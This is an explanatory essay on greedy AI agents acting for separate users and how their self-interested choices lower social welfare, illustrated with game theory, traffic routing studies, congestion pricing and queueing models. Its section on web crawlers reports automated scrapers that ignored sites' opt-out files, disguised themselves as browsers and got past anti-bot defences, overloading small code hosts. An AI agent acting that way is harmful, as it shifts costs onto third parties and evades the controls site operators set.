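# Greedy AI agents acting for different people, and how their choices reduce social welfare

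## What is a greedy agent, and how can each user's gain become everyone's loss?

A greedy AI agent is software that seeks the best result for the person or organisation it serves and ignores the effect on anyone else. One such agent may be just what its owner wants. But when many greedy agents serve different people and use the same road, booking system or hospital, they can leave their owners worse off as a group than if every agent had held back a little. This can happen without malice or malfunction, because each agent's user gets the full gain while most of the harm falls on other people.

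Economists studied the same problem in fisheries long before AI agents existed. Schossau, Shirmohammadi and Hintze (2025) apply it to agents that act for different people in *Incentivising cooperation by judging a group's performance by its weakest member*, the journal version of an argument they first circulated in 2022. They name customer service, transport and health care as fields where autonomous agents increasingly act on people's behalf, and they warn that individually greedy strategies can lower the performance of the whole group. They use their two examples, stop-and-go traffic and network services that fail under competing demands, only to motivate the problem. Their experiments reward small simulated foragers by the score of the weakest in the group, and they disclaim any immediate use for self-driving cars.

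Whether real agents cause such losses in those three fields is therefore a separate question. Mathematical models can show that a loss is possible, studies of people and institutions can show how large comparable losses have been, and experiments with AI agents can show how current systems behave, but none of these can replace the others.

### Agents, users and greed

An agent is a software system that chooses and carries out actions for someone without approval for each step. For example, a program that watches air fares and buys a ticket when the price drops is an agent, but a website that only lists fares is not. The user, whom economists call the "principal", is the person or organisation the agent acts for, such as the traveller in this example. Game theorists use "agent" more loosely, for anything that selects actions according to a strategy.

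*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a shared online service. Many AI assistants, each working for a different user, send requests to the service, which slows down for everyone when there are too many. Each assistant can either take as much as it can get or limit its use so that the service stays available. The assistants do not know one another and have no way to agree on fair use. They also act too quickly and too often for users to approve each request, so users can only set a general policy.

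An assistant that sends requests as fast as a service accepts them is following a greedy strategy, because it seeks the best result for its own user and ignores the effect on others. The user may never have asked for this, since an instruction such as "finish this by noon" can be enough to prompt it.

Computer scientists also use "greedy" in a different sense, for an algorithm that takes whatever looks best at the next step without looking further ahead. For example, someone paying 6 with coins of 1, 3 and 4 who always picks the largest coin that fits will hand over a 4 and two 1s, although two 3s would have been enough. An agent can be greedy in one sense without being greedy in the other. A program that sends the nearest ambulance to each new caller is greedy in the programmer's sense but serves everyone. An agent that plans a month of bookings at other customers' expense is greedy for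 its user, even though it looks far ahead. Schossau and colleagues use both senses in one paper, since they train some of their foragers with a "greedy-epsilon" rule, under which a forager tries random moves at first and, as training goes on, increasingly takes the move with the highest estimated reward.

### Counting what others lose

An externality is a harm or benefit that a choice places on people who had no part in it. Social welfare is the total benefit to everyone affected, minus any harm. Suppose a late party benefits the host by 20 but keeps three neighbours awake, harming each by 10. The neighbours' lost sleep is the externality, and the party lowers social welfare by 10 even though the host gains.

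Researchers measure social welfare in different ways. Willis and colleagues sum the rewards of all players over all rounds of a game. Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024), in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, take the average over players, which ranks outcomes the same way as the sum when the number of players is fixed. Schossau and colleagues look at how the worst-off member does, which can change the ranking because one person may get almost nothing even when the total is large.

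The public goods game shows how each player's gain can become everyone's loss. Four players each hold one unit and decide, at the same time, whether to put it into a common pot or keep it. The pot doubles, and all four split it equally, whether or not they contributed. A player's payoff is therefore the number of contributors × 2 / 4, plus 1 if that player kept its unit.

| Contributors | Each contributor gets | Each free-rider gets | Total |
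|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | – | 8 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 7 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 5 |
| 0 | – | 1 | 4 |

If all four agents contribute, each gets 2. If one free-rides, it gets 2.5 and leaves the other three with 1.5 each. If nobody contributes, each keeps the 1 it started with.

Whatever the other three players do, a player gets 0.5 more by keeping its unit than by contributing it. If all three contribute, the player gets 2 by contributing and 2.5 by keeping its unit. If two contribute, it gets 1.5 or 2; if one does, 1 or 1.5; and if none does, 0.5 or 1. The difference is always 0.5 because a contributed unit turns into two, of which only a quarter, or 0.5, comes back to the contributor, while a kept unit is worth 1. When the free-rider gains 0.5, each of the other three loses 0.5, which makes an externality of 1.5 and a net loss to the group of 1.

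The same tension exists whenever the multiplier is between 1 and the number of players, and it grows as more players join. With 64 players and the multiplier still at 2, a player who contributes 1 gets back about 0.03, although the group as a whole still gains.

The game's only Nash equilibrium is for all four to keep their units. In a Nash equilibrium, no one can do better by changing only their own strategy. A standing crowd at a concert is also in one. Anyone who sits down alone sees nothing, so everyone stays standing, although all would see just as well if everyone sat. The concert is also a social dilemma, a situation in which each party gains by not cooperating, yet all do worse if none cooperates than if all do.

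The price of anarchy measures how much worse such an equilibrium is than the best possible outcome. It is the total cost at the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total cost. If commuters who each choose for themselves spend a total of 120 hours on the road, and the best arrangement of the same trips would take 100, the price of anarchy is 1.2. A value of 1 would mean that self-interest causes no loss. The public goods game counts benefits instead of costs, and its equilibrium yields 4 out of a possible 8, so the players lose half of what they could have had.

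This reasoning holds for a single round. When the same players meet repeatedly, someone who keeps a unit in one round may lose the others' contributions in later rounds, so cooperating can be in a player's own interest.

Research on agents often uses two other games. In a common-pool resource game, players draw on a shared stock that regrows but collapses if they take too much too fast. In Willis and colleagues' version, four players share a stock of 16, which grows back to 16 if each takes 2 but is permanently exhausted if each takes 4. In a collective-risk dilemma, all players lose unless enough of them contribute to a common target. Researchers introduced it to study how groups decide about climate change. *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026) pairs the common-pool game with a threshold game much like the collective-risk dilemma, because the harm comes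 from taking too much in the first and giving too little in the second.

Contributing is not always best for the group, however. In the version that *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) examines, missing the target brings disaster only with some probability. If that probability is below one half, players who care only about the average result do best as a group when nobody contributes. If it is above one half, they do best when they meet the target exactly, since any further contribution is wasted.

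### Conflicting incentives and clashing choices

Groups of agents lose welfare in two ways. In a social dilemma, each agent does better by taking more, but the group is worse off when they all do. In a coordination failure, the agents' choices clash even though no one gains from the clash, as when two people meet in a narrow corridor and both step to the same side.

One way to tell them apart is to imagine that every agent knows what the others are about to do. This solves the corridor problem, since an agent that knows the other will go left can go left too, and they pass. It doesn't solve the public goods game, because a player who knows that the other three will contribute still gets 2.5 by keeping its unit and only 2 by giving it.

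In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) make a similar distinction based on agents' goals. They call a failure to cooperate miscoordination when the agents have the same goal, and conflict when their goals differ. To demonstrate miscoordination, they trained one copy of GPT-3.5, a language model now several generations old, on American traffic rules, under which drivers pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle. They trained another on Indian rules, under which drivers pull over to the left. Copies without this training failed to clear a path in 2 of 40 simulated scenes. The two trained copies together failed in 31 of 40, even though they shared the goal of letting the vehicle through. A newer model might well reason better about the scene, but it couldn't work out by reasoning alone which side a stranger has learned to use.

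Agents can avoid a clash by sharing information or following a convention. One agent can announce what it will do and the rest can fit in with it, because the first has no reason to lie and the others have no reason to deviate. Often any convention will work, as long as they all follow the same one. GitHub, the largest code-hosting site, offers an example from inside a single company. Engadget's *GitHub says commits have doubled in the last four months* reports that after an outage of more than seven hours, GitHub promised retry limits and "variable timeouts" between its own services to prevent "retry storms". A program that gets no answer usually waits and asks again, and if thousands of programs wait for the same length of time, they all return together and crash the service again. Different waiting times spread the requests out without making any program worse off.

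Solving a social dilemma requires changing the agents' incentives. In the four-player game, an agent gains 0.5 by keeping a unit instead of contributing it, so a charge of 0.6 on each unit kept would lead all four to contribute out of self-interest. Binding agreements, and rewards or penalties that agents give one another, also work by changing incentives. Social dilemmas and coordination problems need different remedies. A promise to contribute does little to solve a social dilemma if agents gain by breaking it, and a fine for collisions does not settle which side of the road two drivers should take.

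Real cases often contain some of each. Sourbut and colleagues describe two self-driving cars that choose between a motorway, worth 6 to each, and a beach road, worth 2. If both choose the same road, congestion reduces the motorway's value to 3 each and the beach road's to 0. The motorway is the better choice for either car whatever the other does (3 against 2, or 6 against 0), so both take it and get 6 in total, though they would get 8 if they split up. Knowing the other car's plan does not help, because the car that gives way gets 2 instead of 3. A message would be enough if they had ended up on the same road only because neither knew where the other was going. The two could take turns, which would give each an average of 4, but then each must trust the other to keep its turn.

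The collective-risk dilemma combines conflict and coordination even more closely. Suppose, in the version that Willis and colleagues use, that two of four players must contribute for the group to succeed, that success pays everyone 2, and that a player who does not contribute also keeps 1. A lone contributor gets nothing. A second contributor secures the benefit for everyone and gets 2 instead of 1, so contributing is worthwhile. A third contribution adds no benefit. Each player would like to be one of the two who hold back, which creates conflict, but the group needs exactly two players to contribute, which requires coordination. The total payoff is lowest when only one player contributes, at 3, compared with 4 if nobody does.

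Serving each user better does not solve either problem. Sourbut and colleagues prove that in a game with two players and two actions each, the only Nash equilibrium can leave the users arbitrarily far below their best joint result, even if each agent shares its user's preferences exactly and always plays its best response. The proof does not show how common such games are, but it does rule out the idea that agents need only do what their users want. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to decrease over time as agents become more capable, but warn that conflict may get worse.

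### When self-interest does no harm

Greedy behaviour is often harmless. When an agent picks the best film for its user from a streaming catalogue, the film is still available to everyone else. The choice has no externality, so what is best for the user is also best for the group. A greedy agent causes a problem only when what it takes is scarce, or when the way it takes it slows others down.

Prices can have the same effect where an externality would otherwise exist. A bakery's customers can each buy as much bread as they like because the price of each loaf covers its share of the flour, the labour and the oven. If the shared service in Willis and colleagues' example charged for each request according to the delay it caused everyone else, an assistant that cared only about its own user would send only the requests worth more than the harm they did. This works only if the price affects whoever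 decides and matches the harm. A flat monthly fee fails because extra requests add nothing to the user's bill. Prices also give more weight to the wishes of people who can pay more, which matters much more for a hospital bed than for a loaf of bread.

### The crawlers

Willis and colleagues say that such losses already occur. They write that crawlers, which are programs that fetch web pages automatically, took down some small code-hosting sites by accidentally flooding them with traffic. The crawlers were competing to collect training data for language models, and each crawler's user was a company that wanted the data.

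The notice they cite supports a milder claim. SourceHut (2025), a small host of open-source code, reported in March that aggressive crawlers were disrupting its web pages. The heading gives 168 hours and 30 minutes of "downtime", but that is how long the notice stayed open, and according to the text, developers could still copy and update their code as normal. *Please stop externalizing your costs directly into my face* (DeVault, 2025), a personal blog post by SourceHut's founder, gives a harsher account. He describes dozens of brief outages a week and says that fighting the crawlers took between a fifth and all of his working time. He also disputes that the harm is innocent, because the crawlers ignored the file in which a site asks them to stay away, posed as ordinary browsers and spread their requests over tens of thousands of addresses. Even if the overload was an accident, the disguise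 was very probably deliberate. SourceHut (2026) had to switch off many of its web pages in June when another wave of crawlers got past its defences.

Better figures come from git.kernel.org, which hosts the source code of the Linux kernel. Ryabitsev (2026), in *Creepy crawlies*, reports that 14 to 16 of its 90 processor cores do nothing but prepare pages for crawlers, and estimates, on what he calls generous assumptions, that about 2% of requests are legitimate. To deter crawlers, his team made each visitor's browser solve a small calculation first. The crawlers stopped for a few months, then returned able to solve it. A harder calculation worked for a few more months. Now about a third of some six million daily requests for individual code changes arrive with the calculation solved, while genuine visitors wait for seconds as their phones grow warm. Every visitor must do the calculation,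 its result is useful to no one, and it takes too little computing to deter a company that badly wants the data.

These accounts clearly show an externality, but the greed is less clear because the crawlers do not even serve their own users well. Anyone can copy the entire history of the Linux code, about 1.48 million changes, with a single command. The crawlers instead fetch it page by page from 922 largely identical copies, through billions of possible addresses. A merely greedy agent would probably have used the single command. Part of the damage looks like carelessness, which the crawlers' operators have little reason to correct when someone else pays for the server.

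Ryabitsev says the site usually goes down because of badly designed systems for automatic software testing, not crawlers. In these systems, 20 machines request a copy of the same code at the same moment. This is a clash rather than a conflict, because whoever runs the machines gains nothing from the collision. He suggests that they keep their own copy of the code.

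## What happens on the roads when every vehicle takes its own best route?

A car that joins a busy road delays the other cars on it. This externality is easier to calculate than most because it is measured in minutes. The calculation is the same whether a person, a navigation app or a self-driving car picks the route, as long as each picks the fastest route for its own vehicle.

### Pigou's two roads

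*The Price of Anarchy in Routing Games* (2019) traces the idea that selfish choices are wasteful back at least to the economist Arthur Pigou in 1920, and the simplest example is named after him. Two roads lead from a suburb to a city. The long road always takes 1 hour. The short road takes x hours, where x is the share of drivers who use it, so it is quick when nearly empty and takes 1 hour when everyone is on it. The short road is never slower than the long one, so every driver takes it and every trip lasts 1 hour, as it would if the short road did not exist.

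Now suppose a planner decides how many drivers take each road. The average trip lasts x × x + (1 − x) × 1 = 1 − x + x² hours, which is lowest at x = 1/2. Half the drivers then take 30 minutes and the other half take an hour, so the average is 45 minutes, or 3/4 of an hour. The price of anarchy is therefore 1 ÷ (3/4) = 4/3. Nobody is worse off under the planner's arrangement than before, but it does not last if drivers are free to choose, because anyone on the long road can save almost half an hour by switching.

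Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos proved in 2002 that the price of anarchy is at most 4/3 on any network where the travel time on each road is a fixed amount plus an amount proportional to its traffic. Pigou's two-road example reaches this limit.

On real roads, extra cars usually hardly matter until a road is nearly full, and then delays climb quickly. If the short road takes x⁴ hours instead of x, drivers still all choose it and still need an hour. But a planner who sends a third of them the long way cuts the short trip to 12 minutes and the average to 28, which makes the price of anarchy about 2.15. *Data-Driven Models of Selfish Routing* (2020) gives the same figure as the worst case for the US Bureau of Public Roads' standard fourth-power formula for travel times. *Resource Augmentation* (2020) explains that the price of anarchy has no upper limit as the power increases. With x¹⁰⁰, moving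 fewer than 5% of drivers to the long road would cut the average trip from an hour to just over 3 minutes, but none of them would move voluntarily.

### Braess's paradox

The mathematician Dietrich Braess showed in 1968 that a new road can make every driver's trip take longer. Suppose 4,000 drivers travel between the same two places by a northern or a southern route. The northern route begins with a narrow road that takes T/100 minutes, where T is the number of cars on it, and ends with a wide road that always takes 45 minutes. The southern route has the same two kinds of road in the opposite order. The drivers split evenly, and each trip takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes.

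The city then opens a link from the middle of the northern route to the middle of the southern one, so short that crossing it takes no time. A driver can now use both narrow roads and avoid both wide ones. The first driver to do this needs only 20 + 20 = 40 minutes, and others follow. Even with all 4,000 cars on it, a narrow road takes 40 minutes, compared with 45 for a wide one, so each driver prefers the narrow roads whatever the others do. Everyone ends up using both narrow roads, and every trip takes 40 + 40 = 80 minutes, but a driver who went back to an old route would need 85.

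This is a social dilemma, because every driver would save 15 minutes if they all agreed to ignore the link, but each would then gain by breaking the agreement. Even with the best possible use of the link, where 500 drivers take it and the rest split between the old routes, the average trip would last 64.7 minutes, only about 19 seconds less than without the link.

Whether the link does harm depends on the number of drivers. With 2,000 drivers, it would shorten trips from 55 minutes to 40. It lengthens trips only when there are between 3,000 and 9,000 drivers. Above that, the narrow roads are so slow that nobody uses the link. *How bad is selfish routing in practice?* (2017) calls the paradox prevalent in real traffic networks, but bases this on a 1983 mathematical analysis by Steinberg and Zangwill.

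### How large the loss is in real cities

The worst case is a poor guide to ordinary traffic. In Pigou's example, halving the number of drivers removes the loss, because the short road is then the right choice for everyone. Doubling the number reduces the price of anarchy from 1.33 to 1.14, since half the drivers now have to use the long road anyway. With ten times as many drivers, it falls to 1.03.

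*When is selfish routing bad?* (2017) finds the same rise and fall in a model of Sioux Falls, a city in South Dakota that transport researchers often use as a test case. The price of anarchy is exactly 1 up to about 37,000 trips an hour, rises above 1 in medium traffic, and returns towards 1 as traffic becomes very heavy. The paper also constructs a three-road network that does not follow this pattern, where selfish routing wastes time at every level of traffic.

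Estimates from real traffic also need a model, because nobody has observed a city with optimal routing. Zhang, Pourazarm and colleagues (2016), in *The Price of Anarchy in Transportation Networks*, used traffic data from eastern Massachusetts to infer where people were travelling and how they chose their routes, then compared selfish with optimal routing in the resulting model. *How bad is selfish routing in practice?* instead uses individual trips that students across Singapore recorded with sensors they carried. *Data-Driven Models of Selfish Routing* cites work from 2017 which found that measured traffic is very close to optimal, even against a generous estimate of the optimum. That seems plausible, since a price of anarchy of 2 would mean that better routes alone could double the average driver's speed.

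All these figures are for a fixed number of trips. They leave out a second loss, which arises when people drive at busy times even though their trip is worth less to them than the delay it causes everyone else.

### Charging drivers for the delay they cause

A toll can make drivers take account of the delay they cause others. On Pigou's short road, one more driver lengthens the trip of everyone already there. If a share x of drivers use the road, each spends x hours on it and adds a total of x hours to the others' trips. At the best split, x = 1/2, so the right toll is worth 1/2 hour. Travel time plus toll on the short road is then x + 1/2 hours, while the long road takes 1 hour. The two are equal exactly when half the drivers are on each road, so drivers acting in their own interest now split as the planner wanted.

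The average trip falls from 60 minutes to 45, but drivers are not yet better off. Those on the long road still spend an hour, and those on the short road spend half an hour and pay a toll equivalent to another half hour. The whole gain is in the toll revenue, so drivers benefit only if the city returns the money or spends it on something they value. Deliberately making some roads slower or more expensive can help a little even without revenue. *Improving the Price of Anarchy for Selfish Routing via Coordination Mechanisms* (2012) proves that on two parallel roads this can lower the worst case from 4/3 to about 1.19, even if the added delay or expense counts as a loss.

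In January 2025, New York became the first American city to charge vehicles for entering its centre. According to NBER's *Impact of New York City's Congestion Pricing Program*, the charge is $9 a day for a car that enters at peak hours and $0.75 or $1.50 a trip for taxi and rideshare passengers. *The Short-Run Effects of Congestion Pricing in New York City* (Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues, 2025) compared Google Maps speeds in New York with those in Philadelphia, Boston, Chicago, Atlanta and Baltimore, which had no such charge. The revised version, *The Network-Wide Effects of Congestion Pricing*, finds that the toll raised speeds inside the zone by 11%, with little effect on air quality or consumer spending. Traffic also sped up outside the zone, especially on roads that drivers use to reach it.

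Unlike the drivers in Pigou's example, New York's drivers gained even before the city spent the revenue. Cook and colleagues put the gain at $14.3 million a week or more, most of it from trips that never entered the zone and so were not charged. Jalopnik's *Manhattan's Congestion Pricing Also Slashed Drive Times In The Suburbs* reports a saving of 461,000 hours a week. *Congestion Pricing and EMS Response Time* (Chikish, Colman and colleagues, 2026) found that people who were not driving benefited too, because ambulances reached patients faster. The study compared places on either side of the zone's boundary because a new fire department rule on which hospital to use had taken effect at about the same time and would have distorted a before-and-after comparison.

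The charge is cruder than Pigou's toll. Like any flat fee, it doesn't rise with use, so once a driver has paid the $9, another hour of driving around Manhattan costs nothing extra. It still produced a clear gain because a small drop in traffic on crowded roads raises speeds a lot. This evidence is about human drivers, but a self-driving car that weighed tolls against time for its user would face the same incentive.

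### Navigation apps

Navigation apps already choose routes for millions of drivers. *Integration of Information Patterns in the Modeling and Design* (2017) argues that these apps steer traffic towards a Nash equilibrium that may be inefficient, because they give each motorist a "selfish" route. In its simulation, travel times on the competing routes converge as more drivers use the app. Equal times are a sign of equilibrium but not of efficiency, since in Pigou's example the average travel time is lowest when one road takes twice as long as the other.

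Apps can also do harm before traffic reaches any equilibrium. *Routing Apps May Deteriorate Performance in Traffic Networks* (Bianchin and Pasqualetti, 2020) models drivers who all respond to live traffic reports. When one highway is clear, the app sends many drivers there, and it is jammed by the time they arrive. The app then sends the next group to the other highway, which also fills up. These swings help nobody, so this is partly a coordination failure, much like the programs that all retry a crashed service at the same moment. Bianchin and Pasqualetti propose a similar remedy, which is to limit how quickly drivers respond to a change. They illustrate the model with data from highway sensors, which is weaker evidence than measuring the apps' effect on traffic.

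Drivers without an app would also notice these effects. Cities have recorded many cases of local congestion that apps appear to have caused, but it is less clear whether the apps make traffic worse overall. *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services* (2024) describes earlier research as fragmented and contradictory. It uses GPS records to simulate traffic in three cities, and varies how many drivers follow the routes recommended by Google Maps, TomTom, Bing Maps and Mapbox. In the simulations, the apps reduce carbon dioxide emissions when traffic is light. This fits the theory, since a driver who takes the fastest route on an empty road delays almost nobody.

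### Self-driving cars that learn their routes

Anastasia Psarou, Ahmet Onur Akman and their colleagues at the Jagiellonian University in Kraków simulated what happens when self-driving cars join human drivers. Every vehicle makes the same trip each simulated day and chooses between a few routes. The human drivers remember how long each route took and usually pick the one they expect to be fastest. Once the drivers' habits settle, the researchers replace some of them with self-driving cars, which choose by reinforcement learning. These cars try different routes and come to prefer those that earn the highest reward. A greedy car earns more reward when its own trip takes less time. The cars use small learning programs, unlike the language models that other researchers have used to choose routes.

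In *Impact of Collective Behaviors of Autonomous Vehicles on Urban Traffic Dynamics* (Akman, Psarou and colleagues, 2025), 377 of 1,200 drivers in Csömör, a small Hungarian town, switch to self-driving cars. *Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers* (Psarou, Rams and colleagues, 2026) studies traffic in the German city of Ingolstadt, with 1,035 vehicles, 40% of them self-driving. It also tests a reward that subtracts part of the delay each car causes others, measured by running each day again without that car and comparing everyone else's travel times.

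| Town and reward | Self-driving cars | Human drivers | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Csömör, own time only (Akman and colleagues) | 4.6% faster | 0.7% slower | 1.0% faster |
| Csömör, average time of all nearby traffic (Akman and colleagues) | 23.1% slower | 0.3% faster | 7.1% slower |
| Ingolstadt, own time only (Psarou and colleagues) | 3.7% faster | 1.7% slower | 0.5% faster |
| Ingolstadt, own time plus a tenth of the delay to others (Psarou and colleagues) | 3.8% faster | 1.1% slower | 0.9% faster |

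In both towns, greedy cars saved time partly by delaying human drivers, but the average trip became slightly shorter. Part of that gain may come from fewer mistakes, because the cars replaced people who were also trying to minimise their own travel time but sometimes chose badly, so the result does not show that greed is efficient. In Ingolstadt, the average improved further when the cars also counted a little of the delay they caused others. The benefit of this change to human drivers is fairly secure, but the gain for everyone together is about as large as the variation between the three runs.

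In theory, a car should count all the delay it causes, as Pigou's toll would make it do. In Ingolstadt, however, raising the weight on that delay from a tenth to a fifth lengthened both the self-driving cars' trips and the average trip. The penalty was probably too noisy to learn from easily, because it adds up small changes in about a thousand other trips. Csömör's altruistic cars had a reward that was even harder to learn from. They were rewarded for reducing the average travel time of all traffic within five minutes of their departure, which one car's choice barely changes. They learned poor routes and made traffic as a whole much slower.

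Owners might also prefer not to buy a considerate car. When Psarou and colleagues gave the delay penalty to only the tenth of self-driving cars with the greatest effect on traffic, those cars were 0.2% slower than the drivers they had replaced, while the greedy ones were 4.2% faster. This comparison overstates the disadvantage of being considerate, because the two groups of cars make different trips. When a random tenth received the penalty instead, the considerate cars were 3.5% faster and the greedy ones 3.8% faster, a gap well within the variation between runs. The penalty also takes a lot of computation. Penalising every car took more than 4 million extra simulations, and in a real city no one can rerun the morning's traffic without a given car.

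Other simulations show that cars can do badly because they fail to learn, whether or not they are greedy. In *URB*, Akman, Psarou and colleagues (2025) tested four well-known learning methods in three towns, again with 40% self-driving cars. On the same Ingolstadt network, cars that tried to minimize only their own travel time took 12 to 14% longer than the drivers they replaced, about as long as if they had chosen routes at random. In all three towns, every method did worse than always taking the route that would be fastest on empty roads. Akman and colleagues write that human drivers lost time in every case, but the Ingolstadt results show almost no change for them, at about 4.2 minutes a trip.

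In *Autonomous Vehicles Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Routing Decisions*, Psarou, Akman and colleagues (2025) isolated this problem by removing the conflict of interest between drivers. They gave 22 drivers two routes and arranged the junction so that each driver, and the group as a whole, does best if everyone takes the shorter one. Human drivers settled on the shorter route, with an average trip of 53 seconds. After ten of them switched to self-driving cars, five of the seven learning methods had still not got every car onto that route after 8,000 simulated days (almost 22 years), and the average trip rose to between 67 and 72 seconds. Each car was learning while the others kept changing their routes, so what it had learned could quickly become wrong.

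In such a case, counting the delay to others can help even though it doesn't change which route is best, because it gives each car a clearer signal. In Psarou, Gorczyca and colleagues (2025), *Autonomous vehicles need social awareness to find optima*, doing so shortened human drivers' trips on a similar two-route network from between 61 and 70 seconds to about 51. In a model of the French town of Saint-Arnoult, where 10 of 111 vehicles were self-driving, it saved only 5 seconds out of a combined 27,494, less than the variation between runs.

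The result also depends on how many cars one operator controls. Jamróz, Akman and colleagues (2025), in *Social implications of coexistence of CAVs and human drivers*, simulated a single fleet whose operator assigns cars to two routes to minimise the fleet's total travel time. A small fleet saved time by delaying human drivers, but a large one shortened everybody's trips, and human drivers gained most. A large fleet mostly delays its own cars, so its operator has a selfish reason to spread them out. If the fleet includes every car, its operator's selfish plan is also the best plan for the city. The large fleet's plan was less fair, though, because some cars had to take the slower route. An operator that wanted fewer other cars on the road could also use its fleet's size to slow them down.

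All these simulations come from one research group, and most use the same traffic simulator. The human drivers follow simple rules, and in several studies they stop adapting once the self-driving cars arrive. The results show how such losses could arise and who might bear them, but the percentages are not forecasts for a real city.

### Stop-and-go traffic

Stop-and-go traffic, one of Schossau and colleagues' two examples, can arise without greed. In the best-known experiments, researchers put about 20 cars on a circular track with no junctions or exits. Traffic flowed smoothly at first, but soon cars began braking and speeding up again, one after another, in a wave that moved backwards around the track. The drivers had no faster route to take or place in a queue to defend, and they all would have preferred to drive steadily.

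*Control of multi-agent systems* (2023) attributes these waves to differences in how people drive. Each driver's delay in reacting makes a small difference grow. Suppose a car slows from 10 metres per second to 8, and the driver behind notices a second later. The gap has by then shrunk by 2 metres, and to restore it the second driver has to go slower than the first, perhaps at 7 metres per second for two seconds. The third driver then faces a drop of 3 metres per second instead of 2, and a few cars further back, someone has to stop. This is a coordination failure, although greed may add to it on a real motorway if drivers follow closely to keep others from cutting in.

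Automated cars can damp such waves. *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles* (Stern, Cui and colleagues, 2017) describes field experiments in which one car on the ring could switch to automatic control. In the run that *Control of multi-agent systems* reproduces, a wave became stable after about 90 seconds of human driving. The automated car then smoothed out the wave, which returned when a person took over again. This reversal is good evidence that how one car was driven made the difference.

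An open motorway is a harder test, because drivers can change lanes and leave. *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues, 2023) examined the effect of a single car in one of four lanes, as part of a trial with 100 automated vehicles on Interstate 24 near Nashville. Cameras along the road tracked all the surrounding traffic. The car reduced the swings in speed over time and the differences in speed between vehicles.

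Engineers had programmed these cars to smooth traffic, but an automated car that follows closely and reacts late would amplify a slowdown just as a human driver does. Greed may slow the removal of the waves on the ring, even though it does not cause them. Much of the benefit of a smoothing car goes to the drivers behind it, so its buyer has little reason to pay for the smoothing.

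## What happens in customer service when everyone's agent joins the queue, grabs the booking or haggles?

A queue is like a busy road because anyone who joins it can make others wait longer. Naor (1969), in *The Regulation of Queue Size by Levying Tolls*, borrowed this comparison from traffic economists and showed that queues tend to grow too long when customers each decide sensibly for themselves whether to join.

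### Naor's queue

In Naor's model, customers arrive at random at a desk with one clerk. They all value the service equally and lose the same amount for each unit of time they spend there. A newcomer sees how many people are present and either joins or leaves at no loss. Suppose the service is worth 10 and a customer loses 1 per unit of time. On average, one customer arrives per unit of time, and the clerk takes one unit to serve each. A newcomer who finds nine people there expects to spend ten units of time, nine waiting and one being served, so the expected loss equals the value of the service. Naor assumes that customers join when joining and leaving are equally good, so self-interested customers join until ten are present.

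The tenth customer gains nothing on average, but makes people who join behind them wait longer. To find the best limit, Naor adds up the value customers get from the service and subtracts the cost of the time they spend. When customers arrive as fast as the clerk can serve them and join up to a limit of n, the number of people present is equally likely to be anything from 0 to n. A share n / (n + 1) of newcomers then join, and the average number present is n / 2. Welfare per unit of time is therefore 10 × n / (n + 1) − n / 2.

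| Limit | Share of newcomers who join | Average time each spends there | Welfare per unit of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 67% | 1.5 | 5.67 |
| 3 | 75% | 2 | 6.0 |
| 4 | 80% | 2.5 | 6.0 |
| 5 | 83% | 3 | 5.83 |
| 10 (self-interest) | 91% | 5.5 | 4.09 |

Limiting the number of customers to 3 or 4 at a time yields almost 50% more total benefit than letting them decide for themselves whether to join. Fewer people join, but those who do spend less than half as long waiting and being served. Even turning away everyone who finds the clerk busy would be better than letting customers decide.

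The clerk could turn people away once four are present. Naor warns that this would need careful explanation, since refusing someone who is willing to wait seems to go against common sense. An entry fee of 6 has the same effect. The fourth customer then gains 10 − 6 − 4 = 0 and still joins, while a fifth would lose 1. As with Pigou's toll, customers benefit only if they get the money back. Otherwise, they pay 4.8 in fees per unit of time and keep only 1.2 of the 6.0, less than the 4.09 they had without a fee.

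In this example, an operator who keeps the money would charge too much. The most profitable fee is 8, which reduces the limit to 2 and welfare to 5.67, still higher than with a free queue. *Congestion Tolls for Poisson Queuing Processes* (Hilderbrand and Edelson, 1975) shows that the most profitable fee is also best for society if customers value their time equally and the operator can use a two-part tariff, such as a membership charge plus a price per visit. If customers value their time differently, the most profitable fee can be too high, too low or just right.

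Naor calls some of his assumptions gross simplifications, but argues that self-interest would lead to overcrowding even without them. *On Optimal Balking Rules and Toll Charges in the GI/M/1 Queuing Process* (1971) reaches the same conclusion for more general patterns of arrival.

### When software does the waiting

An agent can hold on the phone, reload a booking page or write a complaint while its user does something else. This makes waiting less of a burden, but in Naor's model the queue grows until longer waits cancel most of the benefit. If each customer's waiting cost falls from 1 to 0.1 per unit of time, customers join until 100 are present, and their average time in the system rises from 5.5 units to 50.5. Welfare rises only from 4.09 to 4.90. It would reach 8.64 if the number of customers present were capped at 13, which is now the best limit.

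People without agents do much worse. If waiting still costs them 1 per unit of time, they join only when nine or fewer people are ahead of them. In the original queue, 10 out of 11 newcomers found it that short, but only about one in ten do when everyone else has an agent.

Agents also make it worthwhile to send requests that nobody would have bothered with before. In Naor's model, customers consider only their own wait when deciding whether to join, so the arrival rate doesn't affect their decision. If arrivals double while a unit of time still costs 1, self-interested customers still join until 10 are present, and welfare falls from 4.09 to 0.99. Capping the number present at 2 would raise it to 7.14. In Pigou's road example, by contrast, the relative loss shrinks again when traffic is very heavy.

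The clerk still needs as long for each customer, unless a program takes over that job too. A user who needs a driving licence for a new job still has to do without one while the agent waits. Where such delays make up most of the burden of waiting, agents change less than these figures suggest. An entry fee still works because the user pays the same whether a person or a program waits, but it has to be higher to make up for the lighter burden of waiting. In the example with 0.1, the fee rises from 6 to about 8.7.

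The number of customers each agent serves also matters. *Multi-Agent Customer Allocation in a Stochastic Service System* (1985) analyses dispatchers who each send their own customers to one of several service centres and try to keep those customers' waits short. The dispatchers reach a Nash equilibrium, but in general their customers wait longer than if a single dispatcher directed everyone.

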